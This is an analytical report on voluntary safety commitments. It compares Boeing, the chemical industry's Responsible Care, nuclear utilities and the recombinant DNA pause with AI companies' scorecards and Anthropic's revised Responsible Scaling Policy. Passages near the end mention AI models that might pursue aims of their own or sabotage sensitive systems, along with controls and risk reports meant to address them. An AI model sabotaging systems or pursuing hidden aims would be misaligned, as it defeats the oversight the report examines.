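The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. The final version acted on readings from a single sensor. A Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether a faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, but the company kept the design. Boeing also had results from a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a delay he considered catastrophic. Certification guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

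Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had doubts about MCAS. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), some raised questions that nobody answered, and others could not speak freely to the FAA's specialists because they had to go through Boeing's managers. AirInsight quotes the committee's conclusion that in several instances employees in this role failed to pass on important information to the FAA.

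Boeing had evidence of the problem before the MAX carried its first passengers in 2017. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the final report. The survey shows that the people whose independence the system relied on often did not feel independent, though it cannot show that pressure changed any particular decision about MCAS.

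In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor activated its MCAS flight-control software. The FAA warned pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for a similar reason, and the FAA grounded the model three days later, after most other regulators had done so. The two crashes killed 346 people and cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

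The House Transportation Committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA. Its *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) notes that staff of the Democratic majority prepared the report. An expert panel appointed by the Department of Transportation had reached a milder conclusion in January 2020. It considered the certification system effective overall and advised the FAA to improve delegation rather than abandon it. Boeing acknowledged mistakes and stressed the changes it had made since the accidents.

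Even on the milder view, the FAA struggled to use its powers in time. After the second crash, it opened two investigations into possible violations of the delegation programme, which press reports linked to undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. In July 2020 the House Transportation Committee (2020) urged the agency to pursue both. A law passed that December gave the FAA a say in which employees a manufacturer appoints as representatives, and protected their right to speak directly to the agency's staff.

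### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Most chemical companies that made voluntary safety promises never faced a crisis on the scale of Bear Stearns or the Boeing 737 MAX. But there were many such companies, so researchers could compare them with companies that had not made these promises.

In December 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged public trust in the whole chemical industry. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. In 1988 the main American trade association for chemical manufacturers adopted Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian companies had started. Members had to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and transporting chemicals safely. For more than a decade each company assessed its own progress and did not need outside confirmation.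 The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but it expelled none during the 1990s.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000). They used 1987 to 1996 data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories must report their emissions of hazardous chemicals. They weighted emissions by toxicity, because a kilogram of one chemical can do far more harm than a kilogram of another. Since large plants usually emit more than small ones, they also compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of production. They then compared the progress of members and non-members.

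Chemical companies that joined Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, tended to be larger and more polluting than others in their line of business. Emissions fell across the industry, but King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and some of their estimates suggested slower improvement. They concluded that companies with poor records could use the programme to improve their image without changing much, because nobody punished them for it.

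This comparison can mislead because a company may join when it expects trouble, such as a plant that will be hard to clean up, and its emissions would then look bad whatever the programme did. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 and statistical methods designed to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution from all plants in the sample fell by about 4% a year over the same period, so the estimated increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

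Such methods depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test, and the finding that the programme worsened pollution is less certain than the finding that it did not reduce pollution. But two studies with different methods failed to find the benefit the industry advertised.

The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident at a member's plant by about 69%. One possible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own property, injures its workers and appears in the news, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people, who may never notice it. If so, the companies followed the parts of the programme that also served their own interests, as the repeated game predicts. The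 study was not designed to test this explanation.

In the mid-2000s the trade association began requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. Research on other certification schemes gives some reason to expect this to help. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits. They found that certified American facilities reduced their emissions more than comparable uncertified facilities. However, these auditors check whether a company has procedures for managing pollution, and a company with excellent procedures can still pollute heavily.

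The choice of auditor matters too. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues showed this in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The law there already required polluting plants to hire private auditors. The plants chose and paid them, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it.

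The researchers worked with the state regulator on a sample of 473 plants. For a randomly selected group, they assigned each plant its auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under these terms were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Because the researchers chose these plants at random, this is stronger evidence than any comparison of companies that chose to join a scheme with companies that did not. But the regulator in Gujarat could close plants, and honest reports may achieve less where nobody has the power to act on them.

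### Nuclear utilities as hostages of each other

The most successful case of industry self-regulation, in American nuclear power, began after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The accident released little radiation, but the utilities feared that another one anywhere in the country would lead the public to demand the closure of every plant. A presidential commission urged them to set and enforce higher standards themselves, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of the year. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared danger.

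A utility that neglected safety put the others' reactors at risk of closure, so they had a reason to stop it rather than copy it. Utilities also had less to gain by neglecting safety. In the 1980s most of them were regional monopolies and state officials set their prices, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor.

The institute wrote standards for running plants, training staff and maintaining equipment that went beyond the legal minimum. Its inspection teams, which included experienced staff from other utilities, usually spent about two weeks at a plant and graded it from 1 to 5. The institute did not publish the grades, but its president discussed them at an annual meeting of the utilities' chief executives. Rees describes how executives with poor grades had to face their peers, many of whom knew enough about reactors not to accept excuses.

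Two outside bodies gave the grades more force. The utilities' mutual insurer required its members to belong to the institute and considered the grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, could fine a utility or close its plant, and executives knew it might act if they ignored the institute.

The institute's inspectors had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little in response. The regulator, the NRC, then learned that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room, and in March 1987 it ordered the company to shut down both reactors.

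The institute's influence grew once the plant was idle. It judged the company's recovery plans inadequate, and in January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, sent the company's leaders an assessment that called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation. The company's chairman and president both left within months. The reactors did not restart until 1989.

Rees sees Peach Bottom as evidence that the institute's peer pressure and federal regulation worked together. The institute understood the plant's management better than the NRC did and could demand changes at the top of the company that no federal rule required. Yet Philadelphia Electric had resisted the institute's criticism for as long as the reactors were running and earning money, so peer pressure alone had failed at just the kind of plant the institute existed for.

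A later case shows that a regulator can also yield to commercial pressure. In 2001 the NRC suspected that parts at the top of several reactors might be cracking, and its staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC agreed to wait until mid-February 2002. When workers examined the reactor, they found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity through the thick steel of its lid, leaving only a thin inner lining holding back the pressure. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely because it wanted to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The institute's inspections had also missed the damage.

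The industry's overall safety record did improve. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s, and no American reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. It is hard to say how much the institute contributed, because every utility belonged to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC imposed many new requirements in the same years. The grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how reliably the institute identified the worst plants. The utilities defend this secrecy by arguing that staff speak more openly to inspectors if their comments will not be made public, which is plausible but also serves the utilities' interests.

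### A research pause with little commercial money at stake

Biologists made one of the best-known voluntary safety promises when they paused some of their own experiments. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain work with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might escape and infect people. No laboratory is known to have broken the pause. It ended in February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its research grants. Scientists who paused their work risked losing a discovery to a rival, but the pause lasted only seven months and almost nobody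 was yet making money from the technique. Genentech, the first major company built on it, was founded in 1976. A year later, a university laboratory in San Francisco that was racing to isolate the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before the institutes had certified it as safe. The scientists destroyed the material when they realised that this broke the rules, and the episode became public only months later.

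### What the cases have in common and what they cannot prove

| Case | Who checked | What a company risked by falling short | Competition | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banks, 2004–2008 | A small SEC team that relied on the banks' own models | Little, since it could leave the programme | Strong | Bear Stearns met the requirements and collapsed |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Refusal of certification or grounding, which the FAA used only after the second crash | Strong | Doubts did not reach the FAA, and 346 people died |
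| Responsible Care before outside certification | The companies themselves | Expulsion in theory | Moderate | No faster fall in pollution, but apparently fewer accidents |
| Nuclear utilities after 1979 | Staff of the institute and of other utilities, backed by the NRC | Embarrassment, higher premiums and closure | Weak | Peach Bottom changed after the NRC closed it |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Fellow scientists | Disapproval | Scientific, hardly commercial | The pause held for seven months |

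Checkers who depended on the company's own figures, or on the company for their careers, were slow to stop practices they had reason to doubt. The nuclear institute had better access and more independent inspectors, but at Peach Bottom it still needed a regulator that could stop the plant from earning money. The experiment in Gujarat supports the same conclusion and is the only evidence here based on random assignment.

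The cases do not show which of these features mattered most, because the features occurred together. The nuclear utilities had inspectors from other companies, a strong regulator, a mutual insurer, a shared fear of closure and little competition. Any one of these might explain their better record, or all of them might have been necessary. Separating the explanations would require industries that combined the features differently, such as one with strong peer inspection and fierce competition, and five cases are too few for that comparison.

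These cases also overrepresent failures, because Congress and inspectors general investigate disasters. Bear Stearns and the MAX are well documented, while companies that quietly delayed a product for safety reasons are not. A good safety record can also mislead. An industry with a 5% chance of a major accident every year would still have a 36% chance of going 20 years without one, and its safety programme would then get credit for what was partly luck.

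Finally, the chemical studies compare thousands of plants but concern everyday emissions, while the banking, aviation and nuclear cases involve severe pressure but have no comparison group. These three cases can show that a particular kind of failure is possible, and sometimes how it happened, but not how likely a voluntary programme in another industry is to fail in the same way.

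## How fully AI companies keep their promises in ordinary conditions

King and Lenox could judge chemical companies by a compulsory public register of emissions, but researchers who compare AI companies have had to rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish. The resulting scores reflect both how companies behave and how much they disclose, and it is often hard to tell the two apart.

### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

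In a study published in August 2025, Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions taken from their wording. On red-teaming, for example, they asked whether the company's own staff do it, whether outside experts do it too, and whether it covers every kind of risk the commitment lists. A company earned a point only if it had published enough by 31 December 2024 to show it met the standard. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. If a question concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

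Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 (76%), which the paper calls substantial agreement, and the whole team discussed the rest. But the companies passed just over half of the questions, so two people awarding that share of passes at random would have agreed about half the time.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

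| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges, and public education | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

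The labelling score is inflated because half of the companies had no flagship model that produced audio or images and received full marks automatically. The other half still averaged 84%. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. All of them also earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards, since each belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because both had agreed to let the institute test their models.

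Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged scores of 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because forum membership was enough to earn two of the 30 points, or about 7 percentage points. The rest may reflect larger safety teams, more thorough publishing or both.

### How Anthropic scored 67% on protecting its weights

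Wang and colleagues scored companies on three questions about the promise to protect unreleased model weights. The first was whether the company stores and handles the weights securely. Anthropic received the point because it had described several measures, including controls that require two people to approve access. It also received the point for a programme to detect threats from its own staff, because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned one.

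The last question was whether only employees who need the weights for their work can access them. Anthropic's policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically state that they restricted access to the weights, so Anthropic received no point. It scored two out of three, or 67%, the same as OpenAI and Microsoft.

If the researchers had accepted Anthropic's description, the company would have scored 100% on this commitment and tied with OpenAI overall. Microsoft received the point for controlling and logging access to its AI technology, although that description, at least as the researchers summarise it, does not single out the weights either. The order of the top two companies therefore depended on how strictly the researchers read a passage about access tools.

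The average for this commitment also depends on how Palantir is scored. The paper's summary gives 17%, but its detailed results give 23%. The difference matches the three points, the maximum, that the detailed results award by default to Palantir, which as far as the researchers knew did not develop frontier models. Those points raise the companies' total from 8 out of a possible 48 (17%) to 11 (23%), and Palantir's overall score from 37% to 47%.

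### What a zero can mean

A company that scored zero on weight security may have poor security or may not describe its security publicly. Wang and colleagues accept that a full description could help thieves. They also point out that only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven promises privately and still score badly.

A low score on rewards for reporting flaws is better evidence of neglect, because a company that wants outsiders to look for flaws has a reason to publicise the reward. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment. But one of them, Cohere, had an invitation-only programme, and the researchers withheld the point because they found too little information about what it did. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no point for them because it had not shown that they covered the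 required risks.

The scoring could also be generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company otherwise worked against the promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although, according to the paper, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. It is hard to see how a large company could fail a promise as vague as "protecting children" under this rule.

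A vague promise can also be almost impossible to keep to a scorer's satisfaction. No company passed the question on helping citizens understand the nature, capabilities, limitations and impact of AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund to educate voters and vulnerable communities about AI, but OpenAI received no point because the fund's description covered only capabilities.

Several companies have published accounts of how they kept the commitments, and some conflict with the scores. Meta claimed it kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that was not already public. Their reading fits the purpose of the commitment better, since companies may need to warn one another about a new jailbreak without publishing it. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security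 flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

In 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the answers as showing more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information or reporting to the public, which broadly agrees with their own findings. However, both exercises relied on what the companies were willing to disclose.

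### Grading the safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, graded what twelve companies promise to do in future in their safety frameworks (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025, revised 2026). They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework scored between 0 and 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully it addressed the point, and "we may" earned less than "we will". The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they considered them, then gave each of four groups of criteria a quarter of the total.

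Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These figures are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that older industries had taken decades to reach. They therefore also calculated the score for a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion. It was 54%, which suggests that most companies could promise much more without inventing anything new.

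| Group of criteria | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Responsibility and oversight within the company | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |

The most common gap was in looking for unknown kinds of risk, where nine of the twelve companies scored zero and the others scored no more than 10%. No company states in its framework what probability of a given harm it would accept. Most promise safeguards against "severe" or "unacceptable" risks but don't define these words precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether the company has exceeded its own limit. Plans for keeping control of a model that pursues harmful aims of its own were even weaker, with a median score of 6%, although reliable methods for this may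 not yet exist.

The gaps in oversight are harder to explain by a lack of knowledge, because banks and other industries have long used risk committees and internal auditors. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising to let external evaluators write up their findings without interference. Companies may allow this in practice, but they have not committed to it.

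Like the White House scores, these grades depend on what the scorers chose to count. Anthropic leads OpenAI only because it scored much higher on oversight. With oversight left out and the other three groups counted equally, OpenAI would have led by about 33% to 29%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were lenient.

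Amazon's scores show how much the choice of documents matters. Wang and colleagues gave it only one of three points for protecting its weights. Stelling and colleagues gave it 74% for security measures, the highest score of any company, because its framework describes them over nearly three pages. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had done better in the earlier study, each received 40%. The two studies used different evidence from different dates, so neither refutes the other, but either one alone could mislead readers about which company protects its models best.

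Other scorecards include a wider range of conduct. The *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, uses 33 indicators in six areas, and the website AI Lab Watch also covers safety practices beyond companies' frameworks. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave them 20% and 21%. They attribute the difference to Meta's framework, which contains more explicit promises than Google DeepMind's about modelling risks and monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind does better where scorers also count safety research and published test results.

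*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026) compares the frontier developers' voluntary commitments as a group with five other arrangements, including the EU's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices. Rost asked the same six questions about each and rated the answers on a four-point scale from "strong" to "failing". Accountability, for example, requires an independent body that can obtain information, demand explanations and impose consequences. Rost rated medical device regulation "strong" on accountability because the regulator can recall a product or withdraw its authorisation. Rost describes the voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six. However, one analyst made all the ratings, and Rost calls for others to repeat them.

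### Scores that leave out the cost

Neither the grades for conduct nor the grades for frameworks measure what a company gave up. In the White House study, publishing a model's capabilities and maintaining a programme against insider threats each earned one point, although the second is likely to be far more expensive. Companies did best on promises that cost them little or helped them sell their products, much as the members of Responsible Care seem to have done. This pattern suggests that commercial interests may influence which promises companies keep, but secrecy could also explain some of it, since weight security is expensive and also risky to describe.

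Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. On 16 of them, the best provision came from a company outside the five they regard as leaders in capability. G42, for example, promises annual external audits of its compliance. The leading companies might learn from such provisions, but Stelling and colleagues point out that a company further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because it faces less pressure to carry them out. A high score may therefore be easiest to earn for a company that doesn't expect its framework to be tested. A leading company can also publish a promise without acting on it. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results.

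There is some evidence that companies act on their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Neither set of scores reflects this, because Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in 2024 and Stelling and colleagues grade only the frameworks. This evidence suggests that companies will add safeguards when they can still release the model, but it doesn't show whether they would have delayed the release if the safeguards had not been ready.

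The most relevant criterion is whether a company promises to halt development until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had the highest score, 50%, each with reservations. xAI's framework, for example, provides only that the company "may" temporarily shut down a system. Anthropic's score is based on its May 2025 policy, before it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

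## How competition changed the companies' written safety rules

Anthropic's unilateral commitment to pause lasted from September 2023 to February 2026. The company keeps every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy online and logs the changes, so outsiders can see how the wording changed, but they mostly cannot verify the reasons.

### From an emergency exception to an escape clause

The 2023 policy matched its capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If Anthropic could not apply the required set, it had to stop. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0 that it defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. It expected to know more by the time it needed them, and it hoped governments would by then help with safeguards too demanding for one company.

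The promise had an exception from the start. According to GovAI, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. The exception would not have applied just because an ordinary competitor was far ahead.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, contained a much wider escape clause, a term that lets a company relax its own requirements. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act. For example, if a rival was preparing to release a model that could help novices make a biological weapon, and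 had built no filters, the 2024 wording would have let Anthropic weaken its own filters, whereas the 2023 wording would have allowed this only if the rival's conduct threatened imminent catastrophe. The clause was in a footnote, so many readers continued to believe that the promise to pause was unconditional.

The same revision loosened some rules that Anthropic had failed to follow. Anthropic's policy updates page (2026) lists four lapses from the policy's first year. In two of them, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and did not design the tests in one field to establish the required safety margin between the model and the threshold. Version 2.0 extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic argued that hurried tests were worse tests and that current methods could not measure such a margin reliably. Both arguments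 are reasonable, and rivals seem to have played no part in the changes.

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy slightly narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, so that the company no longer had to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Until then the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That may be correct, but the timing makes the change more suspect, because Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 safeguards and so had to meet it.

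### What version 3.0 kept, removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety rules, dated 24 February 2026, changed what the company promised to do about more capable models but did not lower any safeguard already in use.

| Subject | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | The same safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
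| Risks that Anthropic cannot reduce to an acceptable level | No training or release | No general duty to stop |
| Protection of model weights against theft by states | A commitment for future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A model that can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher | A written case that Anthropic has made the risks acceptable | No such threshold, only a higher one for AI that greatly speeds up research |
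| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included | Left out, with no reason given |
| Sabotage by an AI model with access to sensitive systems | No separate category | A category of its own |
| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards for higher levels | A public Roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
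| Responsible Scaling Officer, channel for staff complaints, outside check of procedures | Included | Included |

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in some circumstances, set out in an appendix to its policy, but these depend on its rivals. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, which in February meant one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that a competitor introduces, if it can do so at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay anything in the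 meantime.

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race if even one competitor is careless, which is when waiting would set the company back most. The promises to delay also apply only to highly capable models, so they would not cover a model that was very dangerous in biology but could not speed up AI research.

GovAI points out that Anthropic's new policy reverses the old starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements, which it could lower if rivals had weaker ones. It now begins with weaker requirements and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two approaches might often lead to the same decision. They differ when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, which it expects in many cases. It would once have had to keep its safeguards until it had evidence that a rival's were weaker, but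 it can now go ahead with weaker ones until it has evidence that rivals have adopted stronger ones. In the repeated game, this resembles the difference between a player who cooperates until someone else defects and one who waits for everyone else to cooperate first, which means that two players of the second kind never start cooperating.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic had planned to apply safeguards when a model crossed one of its capability thresholds, and had hoped to use the test results to persuade other companies and governments to act too. But the results were ambiguous. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, though passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the outcome was still unclear, partly because more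 powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

Anthropic followed its own rules despite the ambiguity by applying the safeguards as a precaution. But the ambiguity left the company with a weak case for asking anyone else to do the same.

Anthropic also blamed the political climate. It wrote that governments had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety discussions had made little progress at the US federal level. This undermined the original plan, which relied on governments to help once the required safeguards became too demanding.

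Lastly, Anthropic argued that some of those safeguards might be impossible for a company acting alone. It cited a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research organisation, which described its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. However, the standard that Anthropic turned from a commitment into a recommendation was roughly the level below, SL4. The report therefore shows that securing model weights will become very hard, but not that Anthropic was unable to meet the standard it gave up.

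Competition was behind these changes. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as telling *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic could have kept its policy's structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but concluded that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

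These reasons explain why keeping the promise might have forced Anthropic to stop, but they do not show that Anthropic was unable to keep it, since it had promised to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards. To justify the change, Anthropic must also argue that the world would be less safe if it fell behind. That may be true, but any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument and has a strong interest in believing it.

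GovAI made the related objection that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for it. Anthropic has since asked for more, arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency is no longer enough and that governments must play a larger role. Dario Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes laws requiring independent testing and limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. Some critics doubt the company's sincerity. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz relays AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model.

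### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

A strict rule can also distort the tests that trigger it. Suppose a company's testers think there is an even chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. If they declare that it has, the company must hold the model back for nine months while it builds safeguards, but if they declare that it hasn't, the launch can go ahead next week. Without anyone lying, managers can make the second answer more likely by asking for another test or giving more weight to results that support it. The more the company would lose by declaring the threshold crossed, the stronger the temptation to do this.

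According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that the new policy gives it less reason to deny that a model is dangerous, because version 3.0 lets the company admit the danger in a Risk Report and still release the model. GovAI adds that if Anthropic had kept the old escape clause, it would similarly have been tempted to argue that its own model added little to the risk that rivals had already created.

A company's admission that its model is dangerous is less convincing when the company doesn't have to halt development. Halting would have been a credible signal that the danger was real, because the company would have had to sacrifice so much. GovAI expects a report that calls the risk unacceptable, while defending the release, to cause much less alarm. Anthropic also still has an incentive not to declare a model highly capable, since it may then have to submit to outside review or delay the model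 under its promises about rivals. The definition of "highly capable" therefore still matters a great deal.

Under Anthropic's old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue aims of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than the company would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and the requirement to write the case.

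The most worrying fact about the timing is that Anthropic changed the rule when models were already near its threshold. But nothing public shows that a model had crossed it, and Anthropic still accepted some scrutiny despite the uncertainty. It had already promised sabotage risk reports for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 with the February announcement. The change therefore falls somewhere between learning from experience and moving a limit to avoid breaching it.

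### The Pentagon's ultimatum in the same week

Anthropic released Version 3.0 in the same week that the US Department of Defense gave it an ultimatum over its limits on military use. The timing suggests that the company may have softened its policy to placate the government, and its complaint about the political climate shows that politics had a general influence on the rewrite.

The evidence against a direct link is stronger. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of past goals, dates one goal in the new Roadmap to 19 February, five days before the policy came out. Anthropic also released its first Risk Report with the policy, and it could hardly have prepared all these documents in the days after an ultimatum. The rewrite also did not give the department what it wanted, because Anthropic sets its limits on customers in a separate usage policy. Earlier friction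 with the government could still have affected the drafting or the date of publication, but competition and the approaching thresholds are enough to explain the change.

### How GovAI, Karnofsky and Mowshowitz judged the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not later abandon its commitments. According to GovAI, he also calls the retreat from an implied commitment to pause unilaterally the biggest change in the new version.

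Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, reacted rather negatively at first but became more favourable. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, so they believed the world had lost less than it seemed. They valued the Risk Reports, particularly because these also cover models Anthropic uses only internally. But they held Anthropic responsible for the false impression that Karnofsky describes, because the company had never corrected it. They also thought it could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals.

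Mowshowitz was much more critical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he objects that the policy contains no gate that a model must pass before release. He is largely right, because although two senior executives must still give their approval, the policy does not specify a level of risk at which they must refuse, outside the special cases about rivals. He also fears that Anthropic will no longer maintain the practical ability to pause and may therefore never seriously consider doing so.

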